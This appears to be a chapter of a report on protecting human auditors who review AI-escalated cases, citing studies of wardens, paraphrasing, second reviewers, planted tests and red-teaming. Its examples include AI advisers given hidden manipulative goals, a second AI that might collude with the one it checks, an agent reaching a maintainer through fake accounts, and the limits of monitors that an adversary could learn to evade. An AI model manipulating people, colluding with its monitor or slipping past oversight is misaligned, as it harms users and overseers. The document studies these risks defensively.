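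Their alternative sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from letting the AI decide alone outweighs the delay that the post would add for others. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks from the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review. In simulations, this approach did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue.

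Lykouris and Weng don't model an adversary, and they assume that a reviewer can always tell whether a post is harmful. Someone who knew the rule could exploit it by submitting a flood of harmless freight invoices. The queue for freight invoices would grow, so the system would send fewer of them to a person, and a fraudulent one would be more likely to be judged by the AI alone. The flood would also draw reviewers away from other kinds of case.

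### Disturbing material

Some auditors have to cope with disturbing content as well as a heavy caseload. People who review flagged posts, images or chatbot conversations may spend their days looking at violence and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions.

Disturbing material could lead an auditor to look away before reaching the detail that matters, block anything unpleasant to get it off the screen, or become numb to content that should cause alarm. Experienced auditors may also leave because of it, and their replacements won't recognise attacks that the old staff had learned to spot. An attacker could put a shocking image at the top of a case to hurry the auditor past the rest.

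This has an uncertain effect on error rates, because none of the experiments on baggage, mammograms or permission prompts exposed people to disturbing material. Distress doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress than those who had them, but performed just as well. However, their distress came from an hour of dull work, so the result is little evidence of how years of looking at abuse would affect accuracy.

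## What protective procedures achieve

A lighter caseload can keep the registrar alert, but an alert registrar may still believe a forged customs notice. Dassanayake and colleagues sort procedures that deal with the deception itself into three groups. Disruption means changing the messages between an AI system and a person, detection means looking for manipulation as it happens, and fortification means making people harder to manipulate and limiting the harm when manipulation succeeds. They propose five measures and say where they expect each to work, but note that experiments had not yet shown any of them to be effective.

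| Group | Measure | Should work best against | Weak against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Paraphrasing: a second AI system rewrites messages without their rhetoric | Appeals to emotion, social pressure and bias | Bribes, logical arguments, false content |
| Disruption | Inquiry: a second AI system questions claims before a person reads them | False statements | Omissions |
| Disruption | Memory sanitisation: a second AI system deletes personal details from the first one's memory | Blackmail, bribes and appeals tailored to one person | Manipulation that needs no personal details |
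| Detection | Monitoring: a second AI system reads the conversation and raises an alarm | Open threats and offers of reward | Logical arguments, deception |
| Fortification | Training people to recognise and report manipulation | Threats and bribes | Deception |

These measures apply to an escalated case in roughly the same order. Someone chooses what the auditor will read, a second AI system may comment during the review, and the organisation decides how much depends on one person's verdict.

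### Rewriting and questioning the AI's messages

Suppose the museum's agent passes on an email in which the sender begs the registrar to pay by five o'clock and save the exhibition. A paraphrase might say that the sender requests payment today and expects a later payment to delay the sculpture. The registrar learns about the deadline without reading the begging. But a paraphrase of the false customs notice would still be false.

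Paraphrasing probably removes the less effective part of an attack, such as begging. The most persuasive wrong explanations in *When AI Persuades* had a neutral tone, roughly like that of a paraphrase. Paraphrasing can also destroy evidence by making a clumsy forgery fluent. For example, a registrar could no longer notice that a forged message doesn't sound like the lender's director. Keeping the original one click away would preserve those clues, but it would also expose the auditor to the begging.

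Inquiry checks the content of the agent's explanation. Before the registrar reads it, a second AI system might ask where the figure of $18,400 comes from and which clause of the loan agreement makes the museum liable. Claims that the agent can't support never reach her. Questioning every claim would take too many resources, so Dassanayake and colleagues would reserve inquiry for claims that look false or that a decision depends on. They also warn that the two systems could collude during questioning, especially if both are copies of the same model. A weaker model is less likely to collude but may not notice what the agent has left out.

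Inquiry is better suited to catching a dishonest agent than an honest one that has been fooled by a deceptive document. An agent fooled by a thief can answer every question by citing the thief's website, and the second system may accept the citation.

Companies can also reorganise the material without censoring any of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The studies then tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Faster reviews help with workload, but more confidence without more accuracy could make an auditor easier to mislead.

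### Judging before reading the argument

The museum could show the registrar the payment request and the loan agreement, have her record a provisional verdict, and only then show her the agent's explanation. This should stop the explanation from shaping how she reads everything else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists such a record as one of its conditions for effective human review, and suggests tracking how often reviewers' first judgements differ from the machine's.

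Psychologists call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The evidence for it is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which such devices reduced over-reliance on AI more reliably than explanations did, at least for one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing devices failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues recorded a first estimate before reading each answer, but still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

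A first judgement also shows when an argument has changed someone's mind. If the registrar would have blocked the deposit but releases it after reading the explanation, the museum could send the case to a second person who has not seen the explanation. Many such changes of mind will be sound, since honest payments often need explaining. The measure also does not protect against false documents that the registrar reads before her first judgement.

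### Reasons for and against

An organisation can supply an opposing argument instead of withholding the original one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates judging AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had little chance of checking the answers themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

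The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments after the first had answered.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
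|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust, shown in the last column, as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Reasons on one side made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Reasons on both sides produced the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. The paper describes this as the only format that improved people's handling of both right and wrong answers, but its figures show that the summary did too, to a smaller degree.

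The improvement is modest and uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 46.9% and 54.2% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. With these rates in the million-case example, escalation would beat blocking every flagged case only if the harm from a released attack were less than about 16 times the value of a released ordinary case, compared with about 12 times for the answer alone. The ratio for the freight deposit is 37, so even a real improvement of this size would not be enough for the museum.

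Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other format, although it led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. If a company lets its auditors choose the display they prefer, they might therefore pick one that protects them poorly.

When participants said they knew the solution, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw both sides. These figures come from few judgements, but they suggest that a balanced argument might distract an expert. It also matters who writes the case against the answer. The second model in the experiment had no stake in the result, but an agent trying to get a payment approved could write objections that are easy to dismiss.

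### A second AI that warns the auditor

A warden is a second AI system that watches an exchange and privately warns the person of suspected manipulation, but can't block anything. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people recruited online.

Each participant made four decisions, in random order, after talking to an AI adviser:

- which of two candidates to hire;
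- how much access to give a coding assistant that was building a website;
- whether to present a bold or a safe business plan to a board;
- which of three simulated funds to invest in.

The adviser was honest in two of the four conversations. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with a high broker's fee. Only some participants had a warden. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stayed silent or sent a two- or three-sentence note explaining its suspicion and suggesting something to do. The adviser could not see these notes.

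Adversaries got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a difference of 35 percentage points. The rate fell by 45 points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board presentation and 19 for hiring, though the fall for hiring was not statistically significant. Some participants might have made the wrong choice without any manipulation, so not all of the 65.4% can be attributed to the adversary.

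The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In one hiring conversation, the warden flagged an honest adviser for "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate", although raising doubts is part of an adviser's job. The drop in agreement was not always harmful. People who refused an honest request for access to a folder typically offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board scenario, the warden moved people who had honest advisers towards the better plan.

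Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI systems replacing the participants. Adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% of those with one, but wardens also lowered honest agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. A warden no more capable than the system it protected still reduced the adversary's success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%. The result for weaker wardens matters for escalation because an organisation may have to supervise an AI system with a less capable one that it trusts more.

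The wording of the warnings also seems to matter. In simulation, adversaries' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained the concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. But simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so this result may not carry over to them. Simply telling the simulated participants to be suspicious also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

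The adversary was not trained against the warden. It was an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a hidden goal in its instructions, and its general instructions do not mention a warden. The warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure. An adversary that could practise against the warden would probably learn to avoid those signs. It may be able to do so without becoming much less persuasive, since instructions to manipulate did not help the model change more minds on policy in the trials by Akbulut and colleagues.

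A warden is also limited to what it can read, so it will miss a threat the thief makes to the registrar by telephone. If the thief sends her a calm explanation and a well-made customs notice, the warden can't detect the forgery any better than she can, unless it can look up the tariff code or contact the lender.

### Warnings that work without people noticing why

A second trial helps show what kind of warning people use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of its 28 messages were meant to steer them, for example by flattering them, raising a topic they had not asked about, or praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. In two of the five groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked and asked the person to reconsider when a classifier detected such a message.

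People who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% among people who received no help. Half of the unaided group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings. People who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from either group. Each group had only 30 people, so writing a reply may have an effect that the trial was too small to detect. Even so, a company should not assume that making auditors type a justification for every release will protect it.

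In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier raised an average of about four alarms on messages meant to be harmless and missed about one of the ten meant to steer. The warnings still changed decisions. Most cases in an auditor's queue are honest, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false, and the auditor might learn to dismiss them.

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the steering messages, and warnings did not significantly change this. People who resisted the steering therefore often did not report it, so an organisation can't judge its protection by counting auditors' reports of manipulation. The researchers add that a monitor able to change people's decisions without their noticing could itself manipulate them, and recommend independent audits of the monitor.

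### Blocking by default

The organisation decides what happens if an auditor reaches no verdict, whatever she has read. If it blocks by default, a flagged payment stays blocked until someone releases it. A thief then gains little by flooding the auditor with other cases or leaving her unsure. Automatically releasing payments after 24 hours without an answer would undo this protection.

Blocking by default does nothing to protect a registrar who believes the thief, and it leaves honest senders waiting.

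### Second auditors

Requiring two auditors to approve every release sounds much safer than relying on one. If each misses 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss the same attack

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4% of the time. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still releases 20%.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. In the earlier example with 20 kinds of forged invoice, the registrar missed 20% of forgeries on average, but 80% of those belonging to the four kinds that were hard for her. The table adds a colleague with the same average and assumes that the two miss forgeries of any one kind independently.

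| Who must approve | Forgeries of random kinds released | Released if the thief picks the best kind |
|---|---|---|
| The registrar alone | 20% | 80% |
| Two people with the same four weak spots | 13% | 64% |
| Two people whose weak spots don't overlap | about 2% | 4% |

Against a thief who knows the auditors' weak spots, a second auditor adds a great deal of protection if the two have different weak spots and little if they share them. Someone from accounts who has never arranged a loan may therefore make a better second auditor than another registrar, even if both have the same average catch rate.

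An organisation can measure how much two auditors' errors overlap. *Errors in visual search* describes a test in which people look for a letter T among Ls and later see the same displays again. If P1 and P2 are the miss rates on the two occasions, the rate of missing the same target both times should be P1 × P2 if errors are random, and the lower of P1 and P2 if they depend entirely on the display. The same comparison works for two auditors who read the same test cases. They must work separately, because an auditor who sees a colleague's approval first may follow it.

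Research on ordinary errors supports using second readers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory task with mammograms in which pairs of readers missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. The museum could likewise have one person check the payee and another check whether the loan agreement makes the museum liable. But adding reviewers doesn't guarantee good coverage. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the pooled findings of AI reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

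A second auditor is most clearly useful against bribes and threats. The same forged notice may fool both auditors, but a thief who has bribed one still has to bribe the other. The second check nearly doubles the labour, because only cases the first auditor blocks can skip it, and most escalated cases are honest ones that the first auditor will want to release. In the million-case example, first auditors who catch 80% of attacks would pass 89% of their cases to a second auditor. If each auditor wrongly blocks 5% of honest cases, independently of the other, the pair will also block almost twice as many honest cases as one auditor would.

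### Planted test cases

The museum can test whether the registrar still catches forgeries by sending her some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of test for anyone who works with AI advice. An investigator secretly puts a mistake into the advice, and the person passes by rejecting it. Companies already test their staff this way with fake scam emails.

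The investigator first decides what kind of mistake to plant, choosing one that matters but is not too obvious. The investigator then assesses what would happen if the person accepted it, and makes sure that someone can stop the drill before it does harm. At the museum, the bank could hold a planted payment whatever the registrar decides. For decisions where any false advice would be too dangerous, such as those about nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the investigator checks for damage, explains the drill to the person, and gives a warning or training if needed.

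Hunter and colleagues report no trial of their proposal, but other fields use similar tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require airports to plant threat images like those in the baggage study by Buser and colleagues, and that airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many. Some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful. But realistic tests are possible, since none of the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues reported recognising a planted mammogram.

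Ten planted attacks are usually enough to tell a good auditor from a bad one. An auditor who catches 80% of attacks will catch at least six of the ten about 97% of the time, while one who catches 30% will do so only about 5% of the time. Detecting smaller differences between auditors takes many more planted attacks.

Planted cases might also keep auditors alert by making attacks less rare. In the million-case example, raising the share of attacks among escalated cases from 8.3% to 20% would take about 1,600 planted attacks, which would give auditors 15% more to read. A few planted cases won't have this effect. The planted mammograms were so few that cancer stayed rare, and the radiologists still missed many of the cancers.

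Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who are tested in secret may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Planted cases also test staff only against attacks that the designer thought of. If the museum plants the kinds of forgeries that thieves used last year, the registrar may catch all of them and still miss a new kind.

### Training, rotation and distance from the AI

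Training can prepare auditors for attacks they have not encountered. Dassanayake and colleagues propose teaching staff not to trust the AI system, to ask for more evidence or counterarguments, and to discuss important decisions with colleagues. Ditz and colleagues add exercises such as role-play, a procedure for reporting threats, secure channels for whistleblowers and a duty to disclose conflicts of interest. These measures address bribery and blackmail, which changes to the auditor's screen mostly do not. They work only if the auditor believes that reporting a threat is safer than giving in to it.

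The evidence for training against deception is weaker. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some participants on the chatbot's five tactics beforehand and had half of them write an example. Both groups followed about 60% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% for participants without help, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training on emotional manipulation helped people recognise it. They got better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

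Rotation and rest are easier to arrange. If the museum group assigns cases to auditors at random and moves auditors between types of case, a thief can't rely on reaching the one whose habits he has studied, and he has less time to gain an auditor's trust or apply pressure. However, auditors who rotate know less about each museum. Rest breaks matter mainly for people who handle many cases a minute, as in the airport studies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers also practise the task regularly without AI help, to keep the skills they need to check the AI's work.

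An organisation can also limit contact between auditors and the AI agent they judge by hiding the auditors' names from the agent, letting it message them only through the case file, and deleting personal details from its memory. Deleting these details removes material for blackmail, but it is less clear whether it protects against persuasion. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, giving adversaries a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge made no significant difference to their success, although the trial may have been too small to detect one. Deleting memory also removes information the agent needs for its work, such as which freight companies the registrar has already rejected.

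Such limits must cover every channel. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test reached the maintainer through fake accounts on a public site, where no company controlled who could write to whom.

### Red-team tests of auditors

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. It looks for new attacks and keeps changing its approach until something works, so its results are closer to what a determined adversary could achieve than those from planted cases, which test how auditors handle known attacks.

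Dassanayake and colleagues describe how such a test could work for manipulation by an AI system. The red team trains a model to manipulate people and may tell it which protections are in place. The model then works with volunteers on realistic tasks while trying to get them to do something harmful, such as handing over a password. So that the test doesn't understate the danger, the volunteers must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most vulnerable employee, and the model must be at least as manipulative as the one the company wants to use.

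Both conditions are hard to meet. People resist persuasion better when they know they are in a study of manipulation, yet ethical rules limit how much researchers can hide from them. Researchers may not be able to test blackmail, bribery or threats on people. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using AI systems as the targets, but in the warden experiments AI systems responded to protection very differently from people.

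The number of attempts needed is another obstacle. Dassanayake and colleagues' example of a safe level for a model without any protections is 99% confidence that it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Showing this would take about 4,600 attempts with no successes. Software can run that many attacks on a detector in an afternoon, but making that many with human auditors would require a very large experiment. Red-team tests of auditors can find weaknesses with far fewer attempts, but can seldom show that none remain.

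### The warden's effect on a large caseload

The warden has the best experimental support of these measures, so its figures give a rough idea of what protection could achieve. For illustration, suppose the averages from the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues applied to the 900 attacks and 9,990 ordinary cases that the detector flagged in the million-case example.

| | Without a warden | With a warden |
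|---|---|---|
| Flagged attacks released | 589 | 274 |
| Ordinary cases lost because of the warden | none | about 860 |

The warden would stop 315 more attacks but lose about 860 honest cases. If the company already plans to use auditors, adding the warden is worthwhile as long as releasing an attack does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as losing an honest case. The freight deposit's ratio is 37, so the warden is clearly worth adding there.

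The real effect could be quite different. Participants in the trial chose between options rather than approving payments, and half of their advisers were adversaries, whereas 8.3% of the escalated cases here are adversarial. Wardens would also have many more chances to raise false alarms, and adversaries would have time to adapt.

The company could also block everything that the detector flags. Even if its auditors released every ordinary case except the 860, escalation with a warden would beat blocking only when a released attack cost less than about 33 times the value of a released ordinary case. Without the warden, the limit would be about 17. For payments like the freight deposit the ratio is 37, so the company would still do slightly better to block every flagged one.
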